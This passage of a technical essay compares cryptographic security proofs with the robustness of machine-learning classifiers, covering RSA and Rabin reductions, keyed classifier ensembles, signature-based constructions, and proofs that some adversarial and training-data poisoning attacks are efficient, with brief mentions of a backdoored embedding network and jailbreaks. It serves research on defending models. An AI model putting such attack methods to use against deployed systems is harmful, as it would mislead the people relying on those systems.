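Finally, specialists should have tried for years to solve the problem and failed. Their failure is only evidence that the problem is hard, and for factoring there is some evidence on the other side. In *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, Recht (2026) points out that anyone given the prime factors of N can quickly confirm that N has a prime factor below some number k, or that it has none. Problems in which both a yes and a no have quickly checkable proofs tend to have fast algorithms. Recht knew of only three exceptions, including factoring, and the previous week OpenAI had published fast algorithms for some game-theory problems that used to be exceptions too. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported weaknesses in the mathematics behind some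 deployed cryptography, which step seven covers.

Few problems meet all these criteria. Most public-key systems rely either on factoring and its relatives or on lattices and error-correcting codes. Many ciphers don't rest on any single problem, as step six describes. Cryptographers also don't always follow their own rules. Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, complain of a "menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems" behind many published proofs, and five years later Goldwasser and Kalai still saw a sharp increase in new assumptions. It would be unfair to demand that a classifier's hard problem be as old and as simple as factoring, but it should at least be possible to state the problem and set it as a challenge.

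### The RSA problem and factoring

Anyone who can factor n can break RSA, but nobody has proved the converse. A proof would have to show how to factor n using a device that extracts e-th roots.

A device that finds square roots modulo n makes it easy to factor n. For example, 2 and 7 both have the square 4 modulo 15, and their difference, 5, is a factor of 15. Someone who squares 2 and asks the device for a square root of 4 may get back 7 and so find the factor. This method fails for RSA because the public exponent e shares no factor with φ(n), so each number has exactly one e-th root. The receiver needs the root to be unique in order to decrypt. Someone who raises 65 to the 17th power and asks for the 17th root can therefore only get back 65, which they already knew.

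In 1998, Boneh and Venkatesan, in *Breaking RSA May Not Be Equivalent to Factoring*, gave evidence that no such proof exists for small exponents. They showed that any method that factors n using only arithmetic modulo n and a small number of calls to a root-extracting device can be turned into one that factors n without the device. So unless factoring is easy, methods of this kind can't factor n efficiently even with the device. Boneh and Venkatesan stressed that they had found no weakness in RSA, and that extracting roots could be easier than factoring and still be far too hard to do in practice. *RSA+* (2023) points out a possible gap in their proof, which assumes that certain polynomials can't be factored modulo a prime, although some can. The step is sound for exponent 3, their main example, but it can fail for others, such as 7.

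In 2009, however, Aggarwal and Maurer found evidence that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring, in *Breaking RSA Generically is Equivalent to Factoring*. They considered attacks that only add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo n and test for equality, without looking at the numbers' digits. Any efficient attack of this kind that extracts e-th roots can be converted into an efficient factoring algorithm. A method that breaks RSA without factoring would therefore have to exploit how the numbers are written.

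The two results are compatible because they restrict different things. Boneh and Venkatesan allowed any method of extracting roots but limited how the factoring algorithm could use it. Aggarwal and Maurer limited the root-extracting method itself, which let them examine its individual steps. Neither result settles whether breaking RSA is as hard as factoring in general.

People use RSA without knowing whether root extraction is as hard as factoring, because cryptographers treat root extraction as a hard problem in its own right and have spent decades attacking it directly. A classifier wouldn't need a proof linking it to factoring either, if its security rested on a problem that people could attack in the same way.

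### Checking a network is NP-complete

One candidate comes from attempts to verify neural networks. Many networks consist largely of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and we can easily check whether any input with that on/off pattern gets a particular wrong label. But k units can have up to 2ᵏ patterns.

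In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the following problem is NP-complete: given a ReLU network, a range of inputs and a range of outputs, decide whether any input in the first range produces an output in the second. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is the input that produces the output. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

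Such proofs rely on the fact that ReLUs can compute logical operations. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is their logical OR, which is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. By combining such pieces, one can build a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a given logical formula. Deciding whether the network ever outputs 1 is then as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution, the standard NP-complete problem.

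NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The proof uses networks constructed to encode logical formulas, not networks trained for tasks such as labeling photographs. Finding adversarial inputs could therefore be easy for every network in actual use, and the theorem would still hold.

The difficulty also falls mainly on the defender. An attacker needs to find only one allowed change that fools the model on one photograph, while a defender who wants to certify the model has to prove that no allowed change would fool it. For NP-complete problems in general, short proofs that the answer is no probably don't exist, whereas the prime factors of a number prove either answer to Recht's factoring question. So the theorem helps explain why proving a large network safe takes so much computation, but it gives no reason to think that the network is safe.

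Even cryptographers, who can choose their problems freely, have not managed to base encryption on NP-completeness. *On Basing One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* (Akavia, Goldreich and colleagues, 2006) identifies an obstacle for functions where it is easy to count how many inputs produce a given output. If a reduction showed that inverting such a function on average was as hard as solving the worst instances of NP-complete problems, every "no" answer to an NP problem would have a short interactive proof, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

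### An assumption about coin flips

In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) came much closer to what a cryptographer would ask for. They stated an assumption about a simple classifier and proved that, if it holds, a more complicated classifier resists a certain kind of attack.

The complicated classifier depends on a secret table of coin flips. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the defender flips a coin for each class and trains a network to distinguish the classes that came up heads from those that came up tails. One network might learn to separate cats, ships, frogs and trucks from the other six. The defender repeats this M times with fresh coin flips, so each class ends up with a sequence of M heads and tails, called its *codeword*.

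To label a photograph, the defender runs all M networks and finds the codeword closest to their answers. If the answers differ from that codeword in less than a fraction r of the positions, the classifier returns that codeword's class; otherwise it abstains. As in Garg and colleagues' game, an attack that only makes the classifier abstain has failed. The attacker knows the training photographs and the training algorithm, but not the coin flips.

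The assumption concerns just one of the M networks. The attacker has a photograph of class y and wants the network to treat it as class t. They know that the coins for y and t landed differently, but not how the other N − 2 coins landed, and they can't query the network. So they need one change to the photograph that works for almost every outcome of those coins. Shi and colleagues assume that every allowed change fails with some probability δ that does not shrink too quickly as the number of classes grows, meaning that for every c > 0, δ is at least 1/Nᶜ once N is large enough.

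Unlike the assumptions behind RSA, this one puts no limit on the attacker's computing power. Under this assumption, no change works for nearly all the coin flips, so a faster computer would not help the attacker find one. The assumption is therefore more about photographs and the networks people train on them than about computation.

The reduction turns an attack on the whole ensemble into an attack on a single network that the attacker cannot query. The attacker trains M − 1 more networks using their own randomness, since the data and the training algorithm are public. They then run the attack on these networks and answer the attack's queries themselves. One vote out of M rarely changes the result, so the attack produces the same altered photograph as it would have against all M networks, and that photograph must usually fool the missing network too.

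To see why, consider how the altered photograph could pass for class t. The codewords of y and t agree in about half of their places by chance, and there the attacker can leave the networks' answers alone. In the other half, the attacker has to flip the answer, which fails with probability δ. Each answer therefore matches t's codeword with probability at most 1 − δ/2, but the attacker needs a fraction of more than 1 − r to match. If r is less than δ/2, this takes luck, and its probability is at most

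exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With δ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, the bound is about 14 per cent for 100 networks and about two in a billion for 1,000. This makes M look rather like the length of a key, and step five covers whether classifiers really have a parameter that works this way. The defender can't make r as small as they like, because the networks also make mistakes on unaltered photographs, and a very small r would make the classifier abstain on too many of those photographs.

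The theorem covers attackers who submit all their queries in one batch, before seeing any answers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover a standard attack that uses ten rounds of queries, or attacks that make ten thousand or more queries and choose each one based on the previous answer. It also gives no protection against white-box attackers, who could recover the coin flips by running each network separately.

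### The frog problem

To test the assumption, Shi and colleagues trained 40 networks on CIFAR-10, using random coin flips to group the classes. They altered photographs by running two existing attacks on an ordinary ten-class network, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and counted how often the alterations flipped the 40 networks' answers. The assumption seemed to hold for most photographs in nine of the ten target classes. For the tenth, frogs, many photographs were vulnerable. They suspect that frogs look so unlike the other classes that a network learns to detect them separately, whichever classes the coins group them with.

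Even one bad class in ten is a serious weakness. Any wrong label counts as a win in the robustness game, so an attacker can aim for the bad class, "frog", every time.

The frog examples do not strictly refute the assumption, because it only describes what happens when the number of classes, N, is large enough. This is a defect, because CIFAR-10 will always have ten classes, and no experiment on a fixed set of photographs can refute a statement about what happens as N grows. A version that met Naor's standard would name the dataset, the training algorithm and a value of δ. Anyone could then try to refute it by submitting a single altered photograph, and the checker could train new networks with fresh randomness and count the failures. This would be slow but possible, and the frog examples might well refute such a version.

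The experiment was also too small to support the assumption strongly. For any two classes, the coins land differently in only about 20 of the 40 networks, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from zero. And the assumption covers every allowed change, but Shi and colleagues tried only those that two attacks found. They also tested the full ensemble against the ten-round attack, on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. The ensemble resisted well when r was small, with abstentions counted as successes, but the attacker used a simple two-layer network as its substitute.

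An assumption like this earns trust only if many other people try to refute it and fail. Seven years later, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan were still telling their students to expect "New Hard Problems", which suggests that researchers have not settled on this assumption or any other.

### Why no agreed problem has emerged

The most obvious difference from RSA is that the defender of a published model has no secret. This can't be the whole explanation, because some cryptography works without one. A standard hash function is public, and it must have *collisions*, pairs of messages with the same hash, because there are more messages than hashes. Yet nobody can find a collision in a good one. A published classifier could in principle be like this, with adversarial inputs that exist but are infeasible to find.

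Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe a candidate from a 2025 result by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa. It concerns embedding networks, which turn each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Under a new hardness assumption, it is provably hard to find unrelated images with nearly identical lists without the key to a backdoor hidden in the network. However, this hard problem is very new, and the backdoor helps an attacker. Researchers have also considered problems that are hard to learn from examples. Step four explains how hardness can help attackers instead of defenders.

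Designers of hash functions choose every operation to make collisions hard to find, but a training algorithm chooses a classifier's parameters only to fit examples. Nothing in that process makes adversarial inputs hard to find, and if anything, it makes them easier to find. In the small RSA example, the messages 64, 65 and 66 encrypt to 1577, 2790 and 524, so an attacker looking for 65 who guesses 64 or 66 gets no hint that they are close. Developers train a network by making small adjustments to its parameters that improve its output, which works only because such adjustments have mostly predictable effects. Small changes to the input usually have predictable effects too, so an attacker can tell when they are making progress.

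RSA and classifiers also differ in where their instances come from. RSA's users draw their primes from a distribution they chose, and can draw again if they dislike the result. A classifier has to label whatever photographs people give it, and its defender cannot replace frogs with a class that is harder to imitate. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so it is unclear what "hard on average" would mean. Classifiers also have no known counterpart to the trick of multiplying 2790 by 1752. Someone who can attack one photograph in a hundred has no known general way to convert the other ninety-nine into random photographs and then convert the answers back.

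An RSA ciphertext has only one correct decryption, but an attacker trying to fool an image classifier may have many inputs that work. If a photograph has 150,528 values and the attacker may change each by up to 4 brightness levels, there are up to 9¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ altered copies, a number with more than 143,000 digits. Even if the model mislabels only a tiny fraction of them, that leaves a vast number of adversarial inputs, and the attacker needs only one. Hash functions show that a problem can have many solutions and still be hard. But a developer who fixes the errors that known attacks find has little reason to think that none are left.

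### What hidden randomness can repair

A secret key restores the defender's advantage over the attacker, as long as the defender runs the model on their own servers. The keyed defences described under step one have this advantage, and Shi and colleagues added a stated assumption and a proof. But each answer may reveal something about the key, and their theorem covers only one batch of queries. To replace the key, the defender has to train all M networks again.

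Hidden randomness also partly solves the problem that the defender doesn't choose the inputs. Shi and colleagues fix the photograph and average over the coin flips, which the defender controls, so "hard on average" has a definite meaning for each photograph. But whether the coin flips confuse an attacker still depends on what the photographs look like, as in the frog example.

The codewords deal with the attacker's many chances. The altered photograph has to produce answers close to another class's secret codeword, so fooling a few networks is no longer enough, and most failed attempts should just make the classifier abstain. In exchange, the defender has to train and run M networks instead of one, and refuse to label some honest users' photographs. Shi and colleagues also warn that their method combines poorly with the standard way of making a network more robust, training it on adversarial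 inputs. That training usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the defender has to raise r, which weakens the guarantee.

A developer who releases a model for others to download can't use this defence, because the download would include the coin flips.

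## Step three: prove that a successful attack would solve the hard problem

After defining a break and naming a hard problem, the designer has to connect the two with a *reduction*, a proof that anyone with a successful attack on the system could use that attack to solve the hard problem. So if nobody can solve the problem, nobody can have such an attack.

Nobody has proved that a successful attack on RSA would give a way to factor, but Rabin's signature scheme, mentioned in step one, does have such a proof. It uses squares instead of e-th powers, and its proof is short enough to work through in full.

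### Factoring with a square-root machine

Step two gave an example in which two square roots of the same number reveal a factor. To see why, take n = 77. The square of 9 is 81, which leaves remainder 4 on division by 77, and the square of 2 is also 4. So 77 divides 9² − 2², which equals (9 − 2) × (9 + 2). Since 77 divides neither bracket, each bracket must share one prime factor with it. The greatest common divisor of 9 − 2 and 77 is 7, one of the two primes. Euclid's method finds greatest common divisors quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

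Suppose someone has a machine that extracts square roots modulo 77. To factor 77, they pick a random number, say 9, square it, and give the machine the result, 4. Modulo 77, the number 4 has four square roots: 2, 9, 68 and 75. If the machine returns 2, the difference from 9 is 7, which is a factor. If it returns 75, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If it returns 9 or 68, they learn nothing, because 68 is −9 modulo 77, and they try again with a new random number.

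The machine receives only the number 4, and it would have received the same number if they had started from 2, 68 or 75. So whichever root it returns, there is an even chance that the root reveals a factor.

The argument also works if the machine finds square roots for only a fraction ε of random squares. Each attempt then factors n with probability ε/2, so a machine that succeeds on one square in a hundred factors n after about 200 attempts on average. If factoring large numbers is infeasible, so is extracting square roots modulo them, even for a small but noticeable share of squares.

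### What the proof leaves out

A reduction covers only the attacks that the definition describes. As noted in step one, Rabin's proof does not cover attackers who can choose what the signer signs. Signatures in his scheme are square roots, so these attackers can square a number they picked and ask for a signature on the result. The signer then does the job of the square-root machine in the proof, and the attacker finds the factors by the same steps. The scheme is therefore insecure under a stricter definition that allows such requests.

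The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Rabin's reduction loses only a factor of two, but others lose far more. Suppose a proof turns a forger who sees q signatures and succeeds with probability ε into a factoring algorithm that succeeds with probability ε/q. If nobody can factor the modulus with probability above 2⁻⁶⁰ in the time available, and the signer issues 2⁴⁰ signatures, the proof guarantees only that forgers succeed with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The real risk may be much lower.

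Finally, a proof about a mathematical function may not apply to the program that implements it. If a faulty random number generator gives one user the modulus 77 and another the modulus 91, anyone can factor both by computing their greatest common divisor, 7. A program can also leak its private key through the time it takes to decrypt. Neither failure contradicts the theorem, which assumes random primes and an attacker who sees only what the definition allows.

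### A photograph with a signature attached

Shi and colleagues' proof about coin flips, from step two, depends on a new assumption about photographs. Garg and colleagues' reduction for a classifier depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can efficiently forge digital signatures. They say they were the first to prove that computational hardness could help defend a classifier.

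Garg and colleagues start with any classification task and any classifier h, even one that is easy to fool. Suppose the task is labelling photographs, and h mislabels 5 per cent of them when nobody interferes. They define a new task in which each input has three parts: a photograph, a signature on the photograph, and the public key for checking the signature, encoded with an error-correcting code. The correct label is still that of the photograph.

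In a simpler first version, a single signer would sign every photograph with one private key, and the classifier would know the matching public key. But a learning algorithm is supposed to receive only examples, and if it could receive extra information, someone could hand it a robust classifier. Also, nobody without the private key could produce new examples. So whoever creates an example generates a fresh pair of keys for it, signs the photograph with the private key, and includes the public key, but not the private key, in the input.

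This creates a new weakness, because an attacker could replace the public key with one of their own and sign whatever they liked. The error-correcting code prevents this. Suppose the public key has 256 bits, as in Ed25519. The simplest code repeats each bit, say 5,001 times, and the reader takes a majority vote. Changing one bit of the key requires flipping at least 2,501 copies, so an attacker limited to 2,500 changes cannot alter it. The encoded key takes up 1,280,256 bits, slightly more than the photograph if that has 150,528 eight-bit values. Garg and colleagues use a more economical code that works on the same principle.

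The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns h's label for the photograph. Otherwise it returns the symbol ⋆ to report tampering.

The attacker can change at most 2,500 bits. If they leave the photograph alone, the classifier returns either h's usual label or ⋆, so they succeed only if h was already wrong. If they change the photograph, the old signature is no longer valid, and they have to forge a signature on the new photograph under the original key.

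The formal proof turns this into a reduction. A would-be forger enters the signature game from step one and receives a public key. They draw a random photograph, request a signature on it, encode the key, and give the complete input to the attacker. Whenever the attacker makes the classifier return a wrong label for an altered photograph, the altered photograph and its signature are a valid forgery. The attacker's probability of winning is therefore at most h's ordinary error rate plus the probability of forging a signature:

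Pr[attacker wins] ≤ 0.05 + Pr[forgery].

The second term is negligible if the signature scheme is secure. The proof requires nothing of h beyond its ordinary error rate. In the formal version, the encoded key can grow while the photograph stays the same size, and the attacker is allowed more changes as the key grows. With a large enough key, the attacker can replace the entire photograph and signature and still gain nothing.

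### Adversarial inputs that exist but cannot be found

An attacker with unlimited computing power succeeds. Every photograph has a valid signature under every public key, because the holder of the private key could have signed it. If changing 300 bits of a photograph is enough to fool h, the attacker makes those changes and then tries the 2⁵¹² possible signatures until one is valid. The result differs from the original input in at most 812 bits, within the limit of 2,500.

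So the classifier has as many adversarial inputs as h allows, but an attacker with limited time cannot find them. RSA protects messages in the same way, because public information determines the plaintext but an eavesdropper cannot compute it.

A better classifier for the same photographs might be robust even against unlimited attackers, which would make the signatures unnecessary. People, for example, are not fooled by these changes. To rule this out, Garg and colleagues start from a different task, which other researchers had constructed so that no efficient learning algorithm can produce a robust classifier for it. Once signatures are added to that task, any classifier an efficient algorithm can learn is vulnerable to unlimited attackers, but there is a classifier that efficient attackers cannot fool.

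To keep the signatures much shorter than the rest of the input, Garg and colleagues assume one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, a stronger assumption than signature schemes normally need.

### When the classifier has to answer

Returning ⋆ is not always acceptable. A car approaching a traffic sign has to act, even if its software detects possible tampering. Garg and colleagues therefore constructed a second task in which the classifier always outputs either 0 or 1.

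Each input contains a string x and a public key, both encoded with an error-correcting code, followed by n slots that all contain the same string. That string is a valid signature on x if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier outputs 1 if any slot contains a valid signature and 0 otherwise, so it makes no errors when there is no attacker.

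To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker has to spoil the signature in every slot. That takes at least n changes, and the attacker is allowed only a fixed fraction of n. The signature is repeated because flipping one bit would spoil a single copy. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid signature but has to forge it, so efficient attackers succeed with negligible probability. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it into one slot. This works whenever the label is 0, which is half the time, so the classifier does no better than chance under this attack.

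The second construction's task is stranger than labelling signed photographs, because the label is whether the signature is valid and the classifier is a signature checker. The first construction can be wrapped around any classifier, including one for photographs.

### No gap without hard problems

Both constructions assume that some problems are hard. Conversely, Garg and colleagues proved that any classifier that resists efficient attackers noticeably better than attackers with unlimited computing power yields problems that are hard on average.

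The proof generates the problems from the robustness game. Someone trains a classifier, draws a fresh input, and stops just before the attacker's turn. They then write the statement "some allowed change makes this classifier give a wrong label" as a logical formula whose solutions are the successful changes. This is possible because a computer can quickly check whether a given change is allowed and whether it causes a wrong label. New inputs must also be easy to generate.

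Suppose unlimited attackers win 45 per cent of the time and efficient attackers at most 5 per cent. Then 45 per cent of these formulas have solutions, but an efficient algorithm solves at most 5 per cent. This hardness is weak because more than half the formulas have no solution. The proof strengthens it by bundling many formulas into one problem. In a bundle of 1,000, about 450 have solutions, so a problem that requires solutions to any 250 of them is almost certainly solvable. An efficient algorithm solves at most 50 on average, so it can reach 250 at most a fifth of the time. Requiring solutions to many such bundles at once makes the algorithm's chance of success negligible.

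The result is a supply of problems in NP that almost always have solutions, but no efficient algorithm can find them. This is much stronger than the NP-completeness result in step two, which concerned only the worst case. Proving that a classifier has this kind of gap would also prove that hard problems exist, which mathematicians have been unable to do. Any claim that a classifier has this gap therefore has to rest on an assumption, as RSA's security does.

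The converse does not establish that one-way functions exist. Computing a one-way function on a random input produces a hard problem with a known solution, but whoever generates one of these formulas does not know its solution. Garg and colleagues left open whether their gap implies one-way functions. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) derives them from a different gap, between tasks where a robust classifier exists and tasks where an efficient algorithm can learn one.

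### What the signature vouches for

In the first construction, a valid signature shows that a photograph has not changed since someone signed it. It does not show who signed the photograph or where it came from, because each input carries its own fresh key and anyone can generate a key.

In the game this doesn't matter, because the attacker starts from a signed input and can't make enough changes to replace the key. Someone uploading a file to a real service has no such limit. They could alter a photograph, sign it with a new key, and submit it, and the classifier would accept it. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the distance limit, which describes real attackers poorly, as step one showed. A service could accept only keys that it trusts, and step eight discusses systems that do something similar.

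Even with trusted keys, h is as easy to fool as before. If someone puts a misleading sticker on a stop sign, an uncompromised camera will still produce a validly signed picture, and h will receive a picture that includes the sticker. The construction replaces the problem of recognising a stop sign with the problem of protecting a signed file from changes, which cryptographers already knew how to solve.

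Garg and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their task is ad hoc. They answered that a long input can be altered in exponentially many ways, so attackers with unlimited computing power may also do much better than efficient ones on more natural tasks. This argument is weak on its own, because attackers broke old ciphers without trying every key, and step two gave reasons to expect that they can fool ordinary classifiers without trying every alteration.

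The construction shows that computational robustness is possible, and that a classifier can have it even when adversarial inputs exist. Garg and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether anyone could achieve it for natural problems such as image classification.

### Where attacks are provably easy

A year earlier, in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), two of the same researchers, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, had obtained a discouraging answer for a different class of tasks. They studied inputs drawn from a *product distribution*, in which each coordinate is random and independent of the others. They measured changes by *Hamming distance*, the number of coordinates that differ, regardless of how large each difference is.

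Researchers already knew that in such spaces almost every input lies close to an error, provided the classifier makes a noticeable number of errors. The reason is concentration of measure. If a set contains a fixed share of all inputs, almost every input can reach that set by changing about √n of its n coordinates. This shows that adversarial inputs exist, but they could still be hard to find.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that they are not. A polynomial-time attacker can find them for any classifier with a constant error rate, using only the ability to draw new inputs and to look up the classifier's label and the true label of any input. If the classifier's original error rate is μ and the attacker wants to raise it to ρ, the average number of changed coordinates is at most

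(2/μ) × √(n × ln(2/(1 − ρ))).

The bound is sublinear in n, but its constants matter. Consider an attack that aims to raise the error rate to 99 per cent on inputs with 150,528 coordinates. If the classifier is already wrong half the time, the bound is about 3,600 changes, or 2.4 per cent of the coordinates. If it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the bound is about 17,900 changes, or 12 per cent. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the bound exceeds the number of coordinates and guarantees nothing. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later addressed smaller error rates, as well as Gaussian and spherical distributions under L2 distance.

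The theorem doesn't contradict Garg and colleagues' construction, because a signature depends on the photograph it signs, so the coordinates of a signed input are far from independent. Nor does it apply to ordinary photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar. A picture with independent pixels looks like television static. Neither result covers natural images, and attacks on them have not been proved either easy or hard.

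Independence is a much more realistic assumption for training data, because each example is usually drawn separately at random. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved a similar theorem for an attacker who tampers with the training set. If a learning algorithm has a constant probability of mislabelling a particular input, an efficient attacker can push that probability close to 1 by replacing on the order of √m of the m training examples, even if every replacement is correctly labelled. This holds for any classification task, so hardness is unlikely to protect against attacks on training data unless the learning algorithm almost never fails without an attack.

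### Later constructions

In a follow-up, *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022), Garg, Jha and colleagues used signatures to show that limiting the attacker's computing power can also make a smaller model sufficient. Each input in their task contains the correct label, a single bit, in two forms, one signed and the other masked with a long string that is the same for all inputs. A model can read the masked form only if it has learned the string. A large model that stores the string can always recover the label, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. A small model has to rely on the signature, which is enough against efficient attackers. A code narrows a damaged message down to a short list of candidates, and the valid signature identifies the right one, so the small model can recover the label instead of only reporting tampering. Garg, Jha and colleagues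 acknowledge that it remains open whether anything similar happens in real-world problems.

In Garg and colleagues' robustness game, an attack fails if the classifier detects it. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared detecting an attack with answering correctly despite it. In their game, a trainer builds a model and shows it to an attacker, who responds with a batch of inputs that can be any distance from ordinary ones. A defence by *detection* must flag the batch if the model gets too much of it wrong. A defence by *mitigation* must either flag the batch or supply its own mostly correct answers. Neither defence may flag ordinary inputs too often. The defender can keep some information from training secret, and all parties run in polynomial time.

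For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning the model's labels whenever it raises no alarm. In the other direction, the defender compares the mitigator's labels with the model's. If each is wrong on at most 2 per cent of an ordinary batch, they disagree on at most 4 per cent of it, so the defender flags any batch with more disagreement than that. If an attacker's batch makes the model wrong on more than 7 per cent of inputs without raising the alarm, the mitigator must be wrong on more than 3 per cent, which its guarantee makes unlikely. A designer who finds it too hard to label adversarial inputs correctly therefore can't expect detecting them to be fundamentally easier.

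The argument fails for models that generate text, because a question can have many good answers and two good models will usually give different ones. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible and detection is not. Its questions come in levels of difficulty, and answering harder ones requires more signatures, which come only from training examples. A model trained on K examples can answer questions up to a level that depends on K. An attacker can use the model's answers to produce a question slightly beyond that level and then encrypt it. Many ordinary questions in this task are also encrypted, so no efficient detector can tell that this one is unusual. But a defender who draws on the order of √K fresh examples can answer it, and the attacker can't produce anything much harder without forging signatures. For K = 10,000, the defender needs 100 fresh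 examples up to a constant factor, or 1 per cent of the original training data.

This is a second proof that ties a model's safety from adversarial inputs to unforgeable signatures, although it also needs two more advanced tools: encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, and short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of what they prove. Jailbreaks partly motivated the paper, but the theorem gives little reason to expect that developers of real language models could neutralise jailbreaks they cannot detect, because a jailbreak does not usually work by posing a question that the model needs a few more examples to answer.

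### Making adversarial inputs rare instead

Other theorists have pursued information-theoretic robustness, which needs no hard problem because it leaves even an attacker with unlimited computing power few adversarial inputs to find. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (*Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, November 2026) consider inputs whose coordinates are independent Gaussian random numbers. They call a classifier robust if the share of inputs within L2 distance r of a point with a different label is at most K × r, where K is a constant. Their algorithm finds a classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best robust classifier and, up to a constant factor, just as robust.

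Computational hardness is an obstacle to the obvious method, which fits a polynomial to the examples while limiting how much its value can change within distance r of a typical input. Computing that worst-case change exactly is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead add an extra variable to the polynomial and a condition that makes that variable provide an upper bound on the change.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time when K and the permitted loss of accuracy are fixed, but it is far from practical for photographs. With 150,528 coordinates, K = 1 and a permitted loss of 10 percentage points, the formula gives about 10⁵¹⁸ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Known lower bounds suggest that a large class of algorithms would need about as long even to find an accurate classifier that was not robust, so robustness is not the main reason for the long running time. The protected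 distance is also small. With K = 1, keeping the vulnerable share near 10 per cent limits protection to changes of length about 0.1, while a typical input has length 388.

A related approach tries to repair a classifier that someone else has trained. *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model and wants to know whether it is safe to deploy. According to Lange and colleagues, the algorithm either rejects the model or returns a similar one with few inputs near its decision boundary. It makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, but for inputs with d coordinates, the distance it protects shrinks by a factor of √d, which is again 388 for the photograph above. Lange and colleagues write that, for large modern systems, training a classifier that small changes rarely fool "remains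 far from reach".

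## Step four: check whether hardness helps the attacker instead

Garg and colleagues used a hard problem to keep attackers from finding adversarial inputs. But a hard problem obstructs everyone who lacks the secret, which in machine learning can include the defender. A developer may be unable to find a robust classifier even though one exists, and an auditor may be unable to tell whether a finished classifier is robust.

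### The eavesdropper as a learner

Theorists often study learning in the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. An unknown rule from a known class labels the inputs. The learner sees random examples with their labels and must, with high probability, produce a classifier that misclassifies only a small share of new inputs from the same distribution. A class is efficiently learnable if one polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every rule in the class and every distribution.

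In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first presented in 1989, Michael Kearns and Valiant treated an RSA eavesdropper as a learner. She can encrypt any message with the public key, and each encryption gives her a labelled example of decryption. In the small RSA example, she can encrypt 65 and learn that 2790 decrypts to 65. She can turn decryption into a set of yes-or-no rules by learning to predict each binary digit of the message separately. If messages have 2,048 binary digits and an algorithm learns to predict each one with an error rate of 1 in 20,480, she can read at least nine messages in ten.

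The eavesdropper has all the examples she needs. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that with unlimited computing time, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any rule that a small circuit can compute. Decryption is such a rule, because a small circuit with the private exponent built in can compute it. So if RSA is secure, the eavesdropper fails only because she doesn't have enough computing time.

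Kearns and Valiant wanted the simplest rules that are hard to learn, but decryption takes many steps in sequence, so they moved some of the work into the input. In the small example, the receiver squares the ciphertext eleven times, which gives twelve numbers including the ciphertext itself, and multiplies five of them together. If the input lists all twelve, the rule only has to multiply the right five. Listing them doesn't help the learner, who could have computed the squares anyway, but it makes the rule simple enough to write as a Boolean formula of polynomial length.

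Kearns and Valiant concluded that a polynomial-time algorithm for learning Boolean formulas could break RSA. They concluded the same about learning finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory, and shallow threshold circuits, which they described as simplified neural networks. The result holds whatever form the learner's classifier takes, and even if the classifier only has to do slightly better than guessing.

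People nevertheless train neural networks every day. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about algorithms that must succeed for every rule in the class and every distribution. Researchers later proved a similar theorem for networks with only two layers, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that practical networks can still be learnable despite this result. But a proof of learnability has to assume something about the data.

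These theorems also need unproved assumptions. Servedio notes that if P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could learn every rule that a small circuit computes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) observes that cryptographic assumptions give more than is necessary, because they make a typical rule in the class hard to learn, when one hard rule would be enough. Newer assumptions carry the risk described in step two. Servedio recounts that in 2014 three theorists derived several hardness results from a new assumption about random logic problems, and others soon refuted the assumption with an efficient algorithm. Researchers later proved similar results from more standard assumptions.

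### Robust classifiers that nobody can find

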